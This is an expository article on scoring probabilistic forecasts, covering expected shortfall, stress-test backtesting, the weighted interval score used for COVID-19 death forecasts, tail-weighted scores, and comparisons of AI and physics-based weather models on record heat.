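### Expected shortfall needs the quantile beside it

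The Basel capital requirement is now based on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. For a bell curve this is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 99% VaR of 2.33, but it responds to extreme losses that VaR ignores. In the historical simulation above, changing the worst scenario from $4.1 million to $41 million does not change the VaR but raises the expected shortfall by about $3 million. The exception count still tests only the VaR, so a model can pass with the right VaR and an expected shortfall that is far too small.

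Gneiting proved that a supervisor cannot fix this by scoring the expected shortfall by itself. Suppose portfolio A is certain to lose 10, and portfolio B loses 20 with a probability of 1.25% and otherwise nothing. Both have an expected shortfall of 10. If a coin toss decides which portfolio the bank holds, the expected score of any report is the average of its expected scores for A and B. So if 10 were the best report for each portfolio, it would also be the best report for the coin toss. But the worst 2.5% of cases now consist of 0.625% with a loss of 20 and 1.875% with a loss of 10, so the true expected shortfall is 12.5.

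Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed that scoring becomes possible when the bank reports the quantile $q$ and the expected shortfall $e$ together. For positive values, one such score is

$$S(q,e,y)=\frac{A}{e}+\ln e,\qquad A=q+\frac{(y-q)_+}{1-t}.$$

For any $q$ the bank reports, the best $e$ to report is the expected value of $A$. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on $q$, $A$ is the pinball loss divided by $1-t$, so the expected value of $A$ is smallest when $q$ is the true quantile, where it equals the expected shortfall. A bank therefore gets the best expected score by reporting both numbers honestly.

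### Backtesting a stress test

Risk managers also want to know what particular market moves would do to a portfolio, such as a 5% fall in share prices together with a jump in volatility. The standard method changes those market factors, holds all others fixed and reports a single gain or loss. Banks rarely check these numbers, because the exact scenario almost never happens.

*When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (September 2026) avoids this problem by having the risk manager rerun the previous day's analysis each evening for the exact market move that occurred, then compare the result with the actual gain or loss.

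The test used a simulated market with four factors: the S&P 500 index and three that drive the volatility implied by option prices. It ran for 2,000 simulated days to start the methods and 4,000 to evaluate them. The portfolio held options that pay off when the index falls, had sold options that pay off when it rises, and was hedged daily against small moves. Each method was given the day's moves in two of the four factors and had to produce a 90% range for the portfolio's gain. These ranges are narrower than those forecast the evening before, because they cover only the uncertainty left once the main market moves are known.

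The study reported coverage, average width, the interval score, and the root mean squared error, which measures how far the central estimate was from the outcome. Its interval scores appear to be 0.05 times the version used in this report, so the table shows them multiplied by 20. Widths and errors are in dollars for a portfolio with $100 of bought options.

| Method | Coverage | Width | Interval score | Root mean squared error |
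|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model of the simulation | 90.0% | 27.2 | 34.4 | 8.59 |
| Past gains of today's holdings | 99.8% | 163.4 | 163.4 | 13.61 |
| Standard stress test plus its past errors | 92.1% | 53.4 | 59.6 | 9.25 |
| Adaptive range, linear model | 89.8% | 30.7 | 45.4 | 11.05 |
| Adaptive range, neural network | 89.9% | 28.5 | 37.8 | 9.27 |
| Range from similar past days | 90.0% | 28.0 | 35.0 | 8.76 |

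The first alternative to the true model is essentially historical simulation. Its range is six times as wide as necessary, probably because a hedge chosen for today's prices would have been wrong on most earlier days.

The adaptive methods widen their range after a miss and narrow it slightly after a hit, which guarantees the right coverage in the long run. The guarantee is weak because, as the study shows, even a method that always predicts the same number reaches the target by sometimes giving an infinitely wide range. The linear version has a milder form of this problem. Its coverage is almost perfect and its range is only 13% wider than the true model's, but its interval score is 32% worse because its misses incur about twice the penalty.

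The best method gives more weight to past days when the market looked similar. Its squared-error measure is only 5% better than the standard stress test's, but its interval score is 41% better. Giving this method less information about the state of the market widened its range from 28.0 to 37.4 but left its root mean squared error unchanged, because that measure depends only on the centre of the forecast.

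In a second experiment, a manager knew that the risk team monitored only two of the four factors and built a portfolio that bet on the third factor while keeping every standard stress result within $3 of zero. In some of those scenarios, the true expected loss was about $20. The standard stress test's root mean squared error was 5.86, compared with 5.42 for the true model, so checking average errors would have revealed little wrong.

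The width of the ranges did reveal the manager's bet. On one example day, for a scenario in which neither monitored factor moved, the adaptive neural network gave a range of −$6.2 to $10.5 for the manager's portfolio and −$0.9 to −$0.3 for a comparison portfolio that was roughly neutral to all four factors. The method based on similar days also gave a much wider range for the manager's portfolio, with a width of 18.2 against 6.2.

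A method can have good average coverage but poor coverage in extreme scenarios, which matter most in a stress test. In a simpler example with a 50% target, where the underlying model understated volatility, the adaptive method's true coverage ranged from 25% to 69% depending on the scenario. The similar-days method's coverage stayed between 40% and 53%, but it had been given the correct expected gain for each scenario. All these results come from simulated markets with bell-curve shocks, so the study did not test the methods on the fat-tailed losses that concern banks most.

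## COVID-19 death forecasts: the weighted interval score

A bank's value at risk is a single quantile. Health officials in the spring of 2020 needed more of the distribution, because they had to plan for both the likely number of COVID-19 deaths and a plausible worst case. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which began collecting forecasts that April, therefore asked each team for many quantiles.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, set up the Hub with a research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. By May 2022, the Hub had gathered over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. More than 90 teams from universities, government agencies and companies took part, along with some individuals, and all of them could use any data and any method.

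For each place and week, a team submitted 23 quantiles: 1%, 2.5%, every multiple of 5% from 5% to 95%, 97.5% and 99%. These give a median and 11 ranges, the narrowest meant to cover 10% of outcomes and the widest 98%. Teams could forecast weekly deaths from 1 to 20 weeks ahead, though most stopped at 4.

### The formula

Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, proposed a single score for such a forecast. Let $m$ be the median and let $K$ be the number of ranges. Range $k$ runs from $l_k$ to $u_k$ and should miss the outcome with probability $a_k$. If $S_k$ is its interval score, the weighted interval score (WIS) is

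$$\mathrm{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left[\tfrac12\,|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_k}{2}\,S_k\right].$$

A hospital forecast might have a median of 100 arrivals and a single 90% range, from 80 to 130. If 103 patients arrive, half the median's error is 1.5. The interval score is the range's width, 50, which adds 2.5 at a weight of 0.05. Dividing the total of 4 by 1.5 gives a WIS of 2.7. If 150 arrive, half the median's error is 25. The interval score rises to 450 because 150 is above the range, and this adds 22.5, so the WIS is 47.5/1.5 = 31.7.

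The weight $a_k/2$ cancels the factor $2/a_k$ in the interval score's penalty. Written out in full, the score is

$$\mathrm{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left[\tfrac12|y-m|+\sum_k\frac{a_k}{2}(u_k-l_k)+\sum_k(l_k-y)_++\sum_k(y-u_k)_+\right].$$

Every range therefore has the same penalty for each unit by which the outcome falls outside it, and only the penalty per unit of width depends on the range's level. That width penalty is small for a wide range because outcomes should rarely fall outside it.

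Up to a constant factor, the WIS is the mean error plus exceedance penalties from the five-scenario example, with weights set by the quantile levels. If 80, 100 and 130 are three scenarios with weights of 1/12, 10/12 and 1/12, and both penalties are 1.5 per patient, the combined score is 6.67 when 103 patients arrive and 79.17 when 150 arrive. The WIS is exactly 0.4 times the combined score in both cases. The earlier formula places the highest scenario at the (1/12 + 1.5)/(2/12 + 1.5) = 95% quantile, as it should.

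Unlike in that example, the middle values don't all belong at the median, because each of the Hub's 23 quantiles has its own level.

The score is also twice the average pinball loss over the submitted quantiles. On the bad Friday the three losses are 3.5, 25 and 19, which average 15.83. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels, so the WIS approaches it as the number of evenly spaced quantiles grows. Bracher and colleagues compared the two scores on forecasts from 26 models for the 2016/17 influenza season and found that they agreed almost perfectly. With no ranges, the WIS is the absolute error of the median.

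### Width, overprediction and underprediction

The WIS splits into penalties for width, for forecasts that were too high and for forecasts that were too low. The median's error counts toward whichever of the last two applies. The rounded figures for the hospital forecast follow.

| Arrivals | Width | Overprediction | Underprediction | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.7 | 26.7 | 0 | 28.3 |
| 103 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
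| 150 | 1.7 | 0 | 30.0 | 31.7 |

The parts of the score, averaged over many forecasts, help explain why one model beats another. Bracher and colleagues compared two influenza models whose ranges were about equally wide. One scored 0.25 and the other 0.35, in percentage points of doctor visits, and the difference came almost entirely from penalties for outcomes outside the second model's ranges.

The labels "overprediction" and "underprediction" are easy to swap. If the outcome falls below the forecast range, the forecast was too high, and *Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2026) labels the penalty overprediction. The Hub's own evaluation labels it underprediction in a worked example with a range of 40 to 60 and an outcome of 30. In its results, however, the evaluation seems to use underprediction to mean that the forecast was too low, since it attributes those penalties to unforeseen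 rises in deaths.

A single extreme event can dominate one part of the score. Becker and colleagues used the same weights, without the median, for their growth forecasts for the G7 countries. In the year-ahead forecasts, overprediction was the largest part of the score, and the 2020 collapse in output contributed heavily to it.

### What the Hub's evaluation found

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 79 weeks of death forecasts, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. They included 28 models that had submitted complete forecasts in at least 47 of those weeks. The main comparison covered forecasts for the 50 states, one to four weeks ahead.

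Two of the 28 models, a baseline and an ensemble, came from the Hub itself. The baseline used last week's deaths as its median and based its ranges on past weekly changes. At each quantile level, the ensemble averaged the teams' forecasts until late July 2020 and then took their median, which limits the influence of any one extreme forecast.

Not all teams forecast the same places and weeks, so the evaluation compared each pair of models on the forecasts both had made, dividing one model's average WIS by the other's. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, describes the remaining steps, which are to take the geometric mean of a model's $M$ ratios and divide it by the baseline's geometric mean. A relative WIS of 0.8 means about 20% less error than the baseline.

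Eighteen of the 28 models beat the baseline. The best of them was the ensemble, with a relative WIS of 0.61. The table lists it with some of the others.

| Model | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% range | Coverage of 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 0.75 | 22% | 52% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 0.78 | 42% | 77% |
| Hub baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
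| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 46% | 87% |

The ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half for more than three quarters of its forecasts and the only one to beat the baseline in every location. This consistency gives an agency good reason to prefer the ensemble, because the agency has to choose a forecast before knowing the outcome.

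Coverage alone would have given a misleading ranking. The baseline's coverage was almost as good as the ensemble's, but its errors were much larger. The last model in the table had reasonable coverage, but its score was more than three times the baseline's. The error of its median forecasts was 2.74 times the baseline's, so some of its misses must have been extremely large.

The ensemble did worst when the epidemic changed direction. Its forecasts tended to be too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling. In some waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside its 95% ranges. Across the teams, four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, the average 20-week score was 2.9 to 4 times the one-week score,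 and the biggest increase was in underprediction.

### Large places and epidemic peaks

The WIS is measured in deaths, so a state with many deaths affects the average more than a state with few, and a winter peak more than a quiet summer. Cramer and colleagues therefore left the national forecasts out of their averages. They also left out the territories, where predicting almost no deaths was easy and would have improved the average scores of the models that covered them.

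Bracher and colleagues defend the score's extra weight on large numbers. They argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse failure than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, although a percentage error would treat the two as equal. This is a sound argument for an agency deciding where to send staff. It is less convincing for judging whether a model captures how an epidemic grows, because the early weeks of a wave, when warning is most useful, involve small numbers.

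Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, proposed taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before scoring. If an epidemic starts from $y_0$ and grows at an average rate $r$ for $t$ weeks, it reaches $y_0e^{rt}$. A forecast that assumes the rate $\hat r$ then has an error on the logarithmic scale of

$$\bigl|\log(y_0e^{\hat rt})-\log(y_0e^{rt})\bigr|=t\,|\hat r-r|.$$

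On the logarithmic scale, the starting level cancels and the score measures the error in the growth rate. Suppose weekly deaths start at 100 and grow exponentially at a rate of 0.2 per week for four weeks, to 223. A forecaster who assumed 0.1 would predict 149 and be 73 too low, while one who assumed 0.3 would predict 332 and be 109 too high. On the ordinary scale, the forecaster who underestimated the growth gets the better score, although both rates were off by 0.1. On the logarithmic scale, both errors are 0.4.

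The score remains proper because an increasing transformation leaves the best quantiles unchanged. The teams don't have to submit anything new, since the 95% quantile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 95% quantile. But the scorer has to transform the counts before computing the score. When Bosse and colleagues instead scored simulated forecasters on the logarithm of the CRPS, one who understated the true spread by 10% scored best.

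They tried the method on seven models from the European Hub, using forecasts of cases and deaths in 32 countries between March 2021 and December 2022. On the ordinary scale, the ensemble's score for cases two weeks ahead grew roughly as the 0.88th power of the forecast median, so a country with ten times as many cases had about 7.5 times as much influence on the average. On the log scale, the expected scores at medians of 10 and 100,000 differed by a factor of only about two.

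The ordinary and logarithmic scales ranked models in much the same order on any single forecast, but in noticeably different orders on average scores. The ordinary scale penalized models that overshot a peak, and the logarithmic scale gave more weight to missing the start of a wave. The ensemble ranked first on both.

Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every count before taking logarithms, because zero has no logarithm. The choice of 1 matters, since with 0.001 instead, the smallest countries had the most influence. Even with 1, the baseline scored badly because its ranges often included zero, which made them very wide in relative terms.

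It is best to report scores on both scales. This does not give forecasters conflicting incentives, because the same honest quantiles are the best report on each scale. The choice of scale can then depend on the decision the forecast serves.

### How little the tails count

The WIS gives each quantile's pinball loss the same weight, but the losses differ in size. For a forecaster who reports the correct bell curve, the expected loss is 15 times as large at the median as at the 99% quantile. The Hub's six outermost quantiles (1%, 2.5%, 5%, 95%, 97.5% and 99%) are about a quarter of those submitted but contribute only 6.5% of the expected score.

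Suppose a hospital forecaster knows that arrivals follow a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. They report the middle 17 quantiles correctly, but repeat the 10% quantile for the three lowest and the 90% quantile for the three highest. Their 90%, 95% and 98% ranges are then identical and cover 80% of outcomes. Their expected WIS rises about 2%, from 7.55 to 7.71. A manager who used the reported 99% quantile to plan emergency staffing would be short-staffed one day in ten.

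The Hub's results show the same weakness. In the table above, the 95% ranges of USC-SI_kJalpha missed almost half of all outcomes, yet the model scored slightly better than CMU-TimeSeries, whose ranges missed 23%. USC-SI_kJalpha's median was more accurate, which improved its score by more than the extra misses worsened it.

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the actual outcome, which heavily penalises thin tails. Among the influenza models that Bracher and colleagues compared, two produced forecasts with accurate centres but tails that were too thin. These models had fairly good interval-based scores but exceptionally poor logarithmic scores.

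Bracher and colleagues nevertheless prefer the WIS for a new epidemic. Their example compares two forecasts of hospital beds when the outcome is 190. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a 95% quantile of 118, while forecast G is narrower, with a mean of 80 and a 95% quantile of 128. F does slightly better on the logarithmic score because its tail is a little thicker at 190. G does better on the WIS, with 88.9 to F's 105.3 (*Correction*, 2022). A hospital that prepared for G's 95% quantile instead of F's would have had ten more beds, so the WIS ranking is more useful here.

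The logarithmic score is also hard to use in practice with quantile forecasts, because quantiles don't show how probability is distributed beyond the outermost ones. With 50 states, even a perfect forecaster would have about one outcome a week outside the 98% range, and the scorer would have to invent a probability for it. The influenza contests had avoided infinite penalties by cutting the score off at −10, which made it improper.

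The WIS stays proper with any non-negative weights, so it can give the tails more weight. If all 11 interval scores had equal weight and the median had none, the forecaster with the repeated quantiles would score about 25% worse than an honest one, instead of 2% worse. But the scores would be noisier, because each patient beyond the 98% range would add 100 points to that range's score. A few bad weeks could then decide a whole season's ranking.

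A simpler remedy is to publish the outer ranges' results separately. *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, a study of ways to combine the Hub's forecasts, reports the interval score of the 95% range beside the WIS. Cramer and colleagues similarly reported coverage beside their WIS results, without which readers could not see that USC-SI_kJalpha's ranges were poor.

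### Forecasts made with language models

*EpiFlow* calls the WIS the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting, and researchers now use it to test AI systems too. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a system that wrote its own programs to forecast US COVID-19 hospitalisations in the 2024/25 season. The programs' average WIS was 26, against 29 for the Hub's ensemble. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) had language models estimate how much people of different ages would mix in the coming week, and fed the estimates into an epidemic model. The average WIS for hospitalisations over four weeks was 1,298, compared with 2,443 for the same kind of model using data on people's movements. One week ahead, the language-model approach only matched a standard statistical method (782 against 781),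 so its advantage came from the later weeks. If the language models' training data covered that wave, some of the gain could come from memorised data.

Other work in 2026 asked language models for the numbers directly. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, scored forecasts of next-day events with the WIS, using seven quantiles. With Qwen3.8-Max, their system had a relative WIS of 0.737, against 0.871 to 0.933 for five rival systems. It also came first with GPT-5.6 Sol but narrowly lost with the other two models. They took the lower scores to mean tighter ranges, but the WIS cannot show this unless it is split into its parts. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, used the interval score, the one-range version of the WIS, on a log scale. They asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions drawn from the news, such as the size of the year's silver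 deficit. On this scale, an outcome twice the upper end of a range adds 20 × ln 2, or about 14 points, whether the answer is in tens or millions. No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest with 61.5%. Most models covered over 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than the newer GPT-5.4, 74.6% against 75.3%, but a clearly better interval score.

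## Weather ensembles: giving extra weight to extremes

Meteorologists call their set of equally likely model runs an ensemble, and each run a member. ECMWF's ensemble had 50 members in 2022.

The people who use these forecasts care most about storms, floods and heatwaves. These events are too rare to have much effect on an average CRPS, just as the outermost quantiles have little effect on the weighted interval score. Scoring only the days when something extreme happened would give these events more weight, but it can rank a bad forecaster first.

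### The rank histogram

If an ensemble is perfect, its members and the outcome are random draws from the same distribution. When the $n$ members and the outcome are sorted by size, the outcome is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places, so it has a $2/(n+1)$ chance of being the lowest or the highest. With 50 members, the outcome should fall outside the whole ensemble 3.9% of the time, half of that on each side. With nine members it should do so 20% of the time, and with five, 33%.

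A rank histogram counts how often the outcome took each rank among the ensemble members over many forecasts. For a good ensemble, it is flat. If the ensemble is too narrow, the outcome lands in the end ranks too often and the histogram is U-shaped. If the ensemble is too wide, the outcome lands in the middle ranks too often. A steady bias makes the histogram slope. A flat histogram does not prove that an ensemble is good, because errors that cancel out can also make it flat, as they did for two of the forecasters in the simulation by Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery.

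Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, checked ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of near-surface temperature for 2022. The observed temperature was above every member far more often than it was below every member. The ensemble was also too narrow. At short lead times, its spread was only 65% to 70% of the typical error of its average, when the two should be equal.

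### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) notes that economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis gained a reputation for superior skill. It also notes that an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for not warning the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. Italy's Supreme Court later acquitted the scientists. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives an everyday example, a shop where people question the sales forecast only when the strawberries run out by midday.

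Lerch and colleagues used a simulation to show which forecasts score well in such reviews. Each of 10,000 outcomes was the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with variance 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and reported the correct bell curve around it. The "unconditional" forecaster always reported the long-run distribution. The "extremist" always added 2.5 to the perfect forecast. The table gives their average scores over all outcomes and over the highest 5%.

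| Forecaster | Absolute error, all | Absolute error, top 5% | CRPS, all | CRPS, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extremes. Outcomes in the top 5% are usually due partly to luck. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages 0.67, so the perfect forecast is typically 1.33 too low. The extremist's forecast is typically 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. When outcomes are easy to predict, luck matters less, and Lerch and colleagues found that the perfect forecaster then comes first on the extremes too.

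Leaving out the ordinary days is the same as multiplying each day's score by a weight $w(y)$ that is 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 for the rest. Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011 that this makes a proper score improper. A forecaster who believes the density is $g(y)$ gets the best expected score by reporting a density proportional to $w(y)\,g(y)$.

Suppose a hospital reviews its forecasts only after days with more than 120 arrivals. A forecaster who believes that arrivals follow a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15 sees a 9% chance of such a day. They score best by reporting every day that arrivals are certain to exceed 120 and will probably be around 125. They aren't penalized for false alarms, because the hospital doesn't review forecasts for quieter days. The hospital could safely review the days on which the *forecast* was above 120, since that choice doesn't depend on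 the outcome.

Counting how many extremes an ensemble missed has the same fault. In the simulation above, the outcome is higher than every member of an ensemble of 50 draws from the perfect forecast 2% of the time. Among the top 5% of outcomes, this happens about 24% of the time, so a forecaster could miss about a quarter of the extremes this way without doing anything wrong.

### The threshold-weighted CRPS

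The remedy is to weight the values being forecast and keep every day in the average. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between the forecast's staircase and the outcome's, and the threshold-weighted CRPS counts only the part above a threshold $t$. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, showed that this is the ordinary CRPS after a simple change to the numbers. Replace every scenario below the threshold, and the outcome if it is below, by the threshold itself:

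$$\mathrm{twCRPS}=\sum_i w_i\,|v(x_i)-v(y)|-\frac12\sum_i\sum_j w_iw_j\,|v(x_i)-v(x_j)|,\qquad v(x)=\max(x,t).$$

The replacement leaves both staircases unchanged above the threshold. Below it, both are now flat at zero, so there is no gap to count.

A threshold of 120 raises the first four of the hospital's five scenarios (80, 95, 100, 108 and 130) to 120 and leaves 130 unchanged. If 103 patients arrive, the outcome is also raised to 120. The mean error is then 10/5 = 2 and the credit for spread is 1.6, so the score is 0.4. If 150 patients arrive, the mean error is 28 and the score is 28 − 1.6 = 26.4. The table compares these scores with those of two forecasters who each give a single number five times.

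| Forecast | 103 arrive | 150 arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 95, 100, 108, 130 | 0.4 | 26.4 |
| 100 five times | 0 | 30 |
| 150 five times | 30 | 0 |

A hospital that scored only the bad Fridays would always rank the third forecaster best. The threshold-weighted score also adds a 30-point penalty for each of that forecaster's false alarms. If every Friday brings either 103 or 150 patients, the third forecaster beats the five scenarios only when more than 53% of Fridays are bad, and the forecaster who always writes 100 beats them only when fewer than 10% are.

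In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, with the threshold at the 95th percentile, the extremist scored 0.575, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the perfect forecaster 0.018. The extremist again ranks last, but the other two are only about 5% apart, compared with about 20% on the ordinary CRPS.

### Choosing the weight, with few extremes to score

The ranking can depend on the threshold. The hospital's five scenarios and the five copies of 100 get different scores at a threshold of 120, but the same score at 135 whatever happens, because neither forecast has a scenario above 135. Allen (2023) points out in *Weighted scoringRules* that the ranking of two imperfect forecasts can reverse when the weight changes. Every real forecast is imperfect, so the scorer should fix the threshold before seeing the results and tie it to a decision, such as the number of arrivals at which the hospital must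 call in extra staff.

A weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 around the threshold gives ordinary values some influence too. With one such weight, Lerch and colleagues found a clearer difference between the perfect forecaster, which scored 0.053, and the unconditional one, which scored 0.062.

Giving extremes more weight cannot make up for having too few of them. Lerch and colleagues tested how often each score could distinguish a normal distribution from one with the same variance but thicker tails, choosing the sample size so that about five outcomes would fall beyond the threshold. When the threshold was far out in the tail, the ordinary logarithmic score detected the difference much more often than any of the weighted scores did.

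There is a theoretical reason for this. The most powerful test between two fully specified distributions compares how probable each one makes the whole sample, which is equivalent to comparing their total logarithmic scores. A weighted score ignores most of the information in the ordinary outcomes. Allen's argument for weighted scores is that when a difference does appear, it is easier to interpret because the scorer knows which outcomes it came from.

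Proper scores have a further limit that unlimited data would not remove. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that for any proper score, there is a forecast with the wrong tail whose expected score is as close as you like to that of the true distribution. Suppose the hospital forecaster with the correct bell curve adds a 0.1% chance of 300 arrivals. The forecast now predicts, about once every three years, a catastrophe that will in effect never happen. Its expected CRPS rises by only 0.0002, from about 8.5, and the threshold-weighted version rises by about as little. Allen, Koh and colleagues proved in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) that using several proper scores together does not solve the problem.

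### Tail calibration

Allen, Koh and colleagues proposed checking the tail directly, with two tests above a high threshold $t$. The first tests whether the number of outcomes above $t$ matches the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding $t$. The occurrence ratio is that number divided by that sum, so a ratio above 1 means that the forecast probabilities of extremes were too low.

The second test concerns how severe the extremes are. For each outcome $y$ above the threshold, the scorer computes

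$$F_t(y)=\frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)},$$

where $F(y)$ is the forecast probability of a value at or below $y$. Suppose the hospital's forecast gave a 10% chance of more than 120 arrivals and a 4% chance of more than 130. If 130 arrive, the result is (0.96 − 0.90)/0.10 = 0.6. Over many extreme days, these results should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Selecting days by their outcome does no harm here, because the formula applies the same selection to the forecast.

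A forecast has to pass both tests. A forecaster who makes every extreme ten times too likely, but gets the distribution of their sizes right, passes the second test and fails the first. Tail calibration should be used alongside a score, because a forecaster who always reports the long-run distribution passes both tests without being informative.

Allen, Koh and colleagues applied the tests to 81,548 one-day-ahead rain forecasts at 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. ECMWF's raw ensemble was badly calibrated in the tail, and its calibration worsened as the threshold rose from 5 to 15 mm a day. They then corrected the ensemble statistically in two ways, one assuming that rain follows a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value distribution, which has a thicker upper tail. Both corrected forecasts looked reliable overall, but the logistic version made heavy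 rain far too unlikely.

The logistic version nevertheless had the better CRPS, by about 1%, so choosing by that score would have favored the forecast that understated heavy rain. The thicker-tailed version was much better in the tail, though it did not pass every formal test. Those tests are probably too strict, because they assume independent cases and one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations on the same day.

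### Training models on tail-weighted scores

If errors in the tail barely affect the CRPS, training a model on it does little to correct them. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) trained the same neural network 100 times to forecast wind speed at 124 weather stations, changing only the random elements of training. All the versions had almost the same CRPS and were well calibrated overall, but in strong winds some were fairly reliable and others were badly wrong.

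They then changed the models' training loss. They defined strong wind as anything above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5% of observations. The new loss was the CRPS plus five times either the threshold-weighted CRPS or a direct measure of tail miscalibration. The first version is itself a threshold-weighted CRPS, with a weight of 1 below the threshold and 6 above it, so it remains strictly proper.

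They tried this on three kinds of model that correct three-day-ahead forecasts from the Met Office, Britain's weather service. The simplest adjusts the ensemble's mean and spread with a linear formula. The second is the neural network, and the third is a generative network that produces samples of possible wind speeds. The table gives the improvement over training on the CRPS alone, measured on later data. Negative numbers mean a worse result.

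| Model | Added in training | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.09% | −14% | +45% |
| Linear | Tail miscalibration | −4.77% | −187% | +65% |
| Neural network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.11% | +10% | +49% |
| Neural network | Tail miscalibration | −0.12% | −16% | +2% |
| Generative | Threshold-weighted CRPS | −0.15% | +1% | +49% |
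| Generative | Tail miscalibration | −0.98% | −42% | +57% |

Improving calibration in the tail makes the forecasts worse elsewhere, by an amount that depends heavily on the method. Adding the threshold-weighted CRPS removed almost half of the tail miscalibration in all three models and reduced accuracy by about a tenth of a percent. Only the linear model's overall calibration got worse. The direct penalty improved the tail more for two of the models, but with much larger losses elsewhere. The linear model's figure of −187% for overall calibration exaggerates the loss, because its overall miscalibration was small to begin with and the gain in the tail was larger in absolute terms.

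The threshold-weighted CRPS improved by less than 0.5% in every case. Training on it made the stated probabilities of strong wind more trustworthy without making the forecasts noticeably more accurate. These results are for one threshold and one lead time. The multiplier of five has no natural meaning, so anyone copying the method would have to find their own value.

### AI weather models and record heat

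AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. Most have beaten physics-based models on average scores, but it has been unclear whether they can forecast weather more extreme than any in their training data.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared ECMWF's single high-resolution run, HRES, with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. HRES had smaller errors on records of heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, counting each grid point and time separately. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

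Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that scoring only the records leads to the forecaster's dilemma, so they also selected cases by the forecast. HRES still did better.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues objected that the comparison was between two different kinds of forecast. Developers trained these AI models to minimize squared error, so each forecast estimates the average of all the possible outcomes, which is milder than the extremes it includes. HRES forecasts one possible outcome, which can overshoot. This explains much of the AI models' mildness, but perhaps not all of HRES's lead. Zhang and colleagues also shifted each model's forecasts up and down, trading false alarms against missed records. That should help a model that is merely too mild, but HRES still did better.

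In their own comparison, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues used only ensembles and proper scores. They tested 2022 land temperature forecasts from two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, and from a statistically corrected version of ECMWF's ensemble, which they included because weather services rarely publish raw output. The ensembles had between 50 and 64 members, so they used the "fair" form of the scores, which doesn't favour larger ensembles. The two score columns give the improvement over ECMWF's raw ensemble three days ahead, and the second uses the local record as its threshold. The last column covers lead times from 12 hours to five days.

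| Ensemble | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS, records | Occurrence ratio, records | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | – | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 11–12% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 20% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 22–24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

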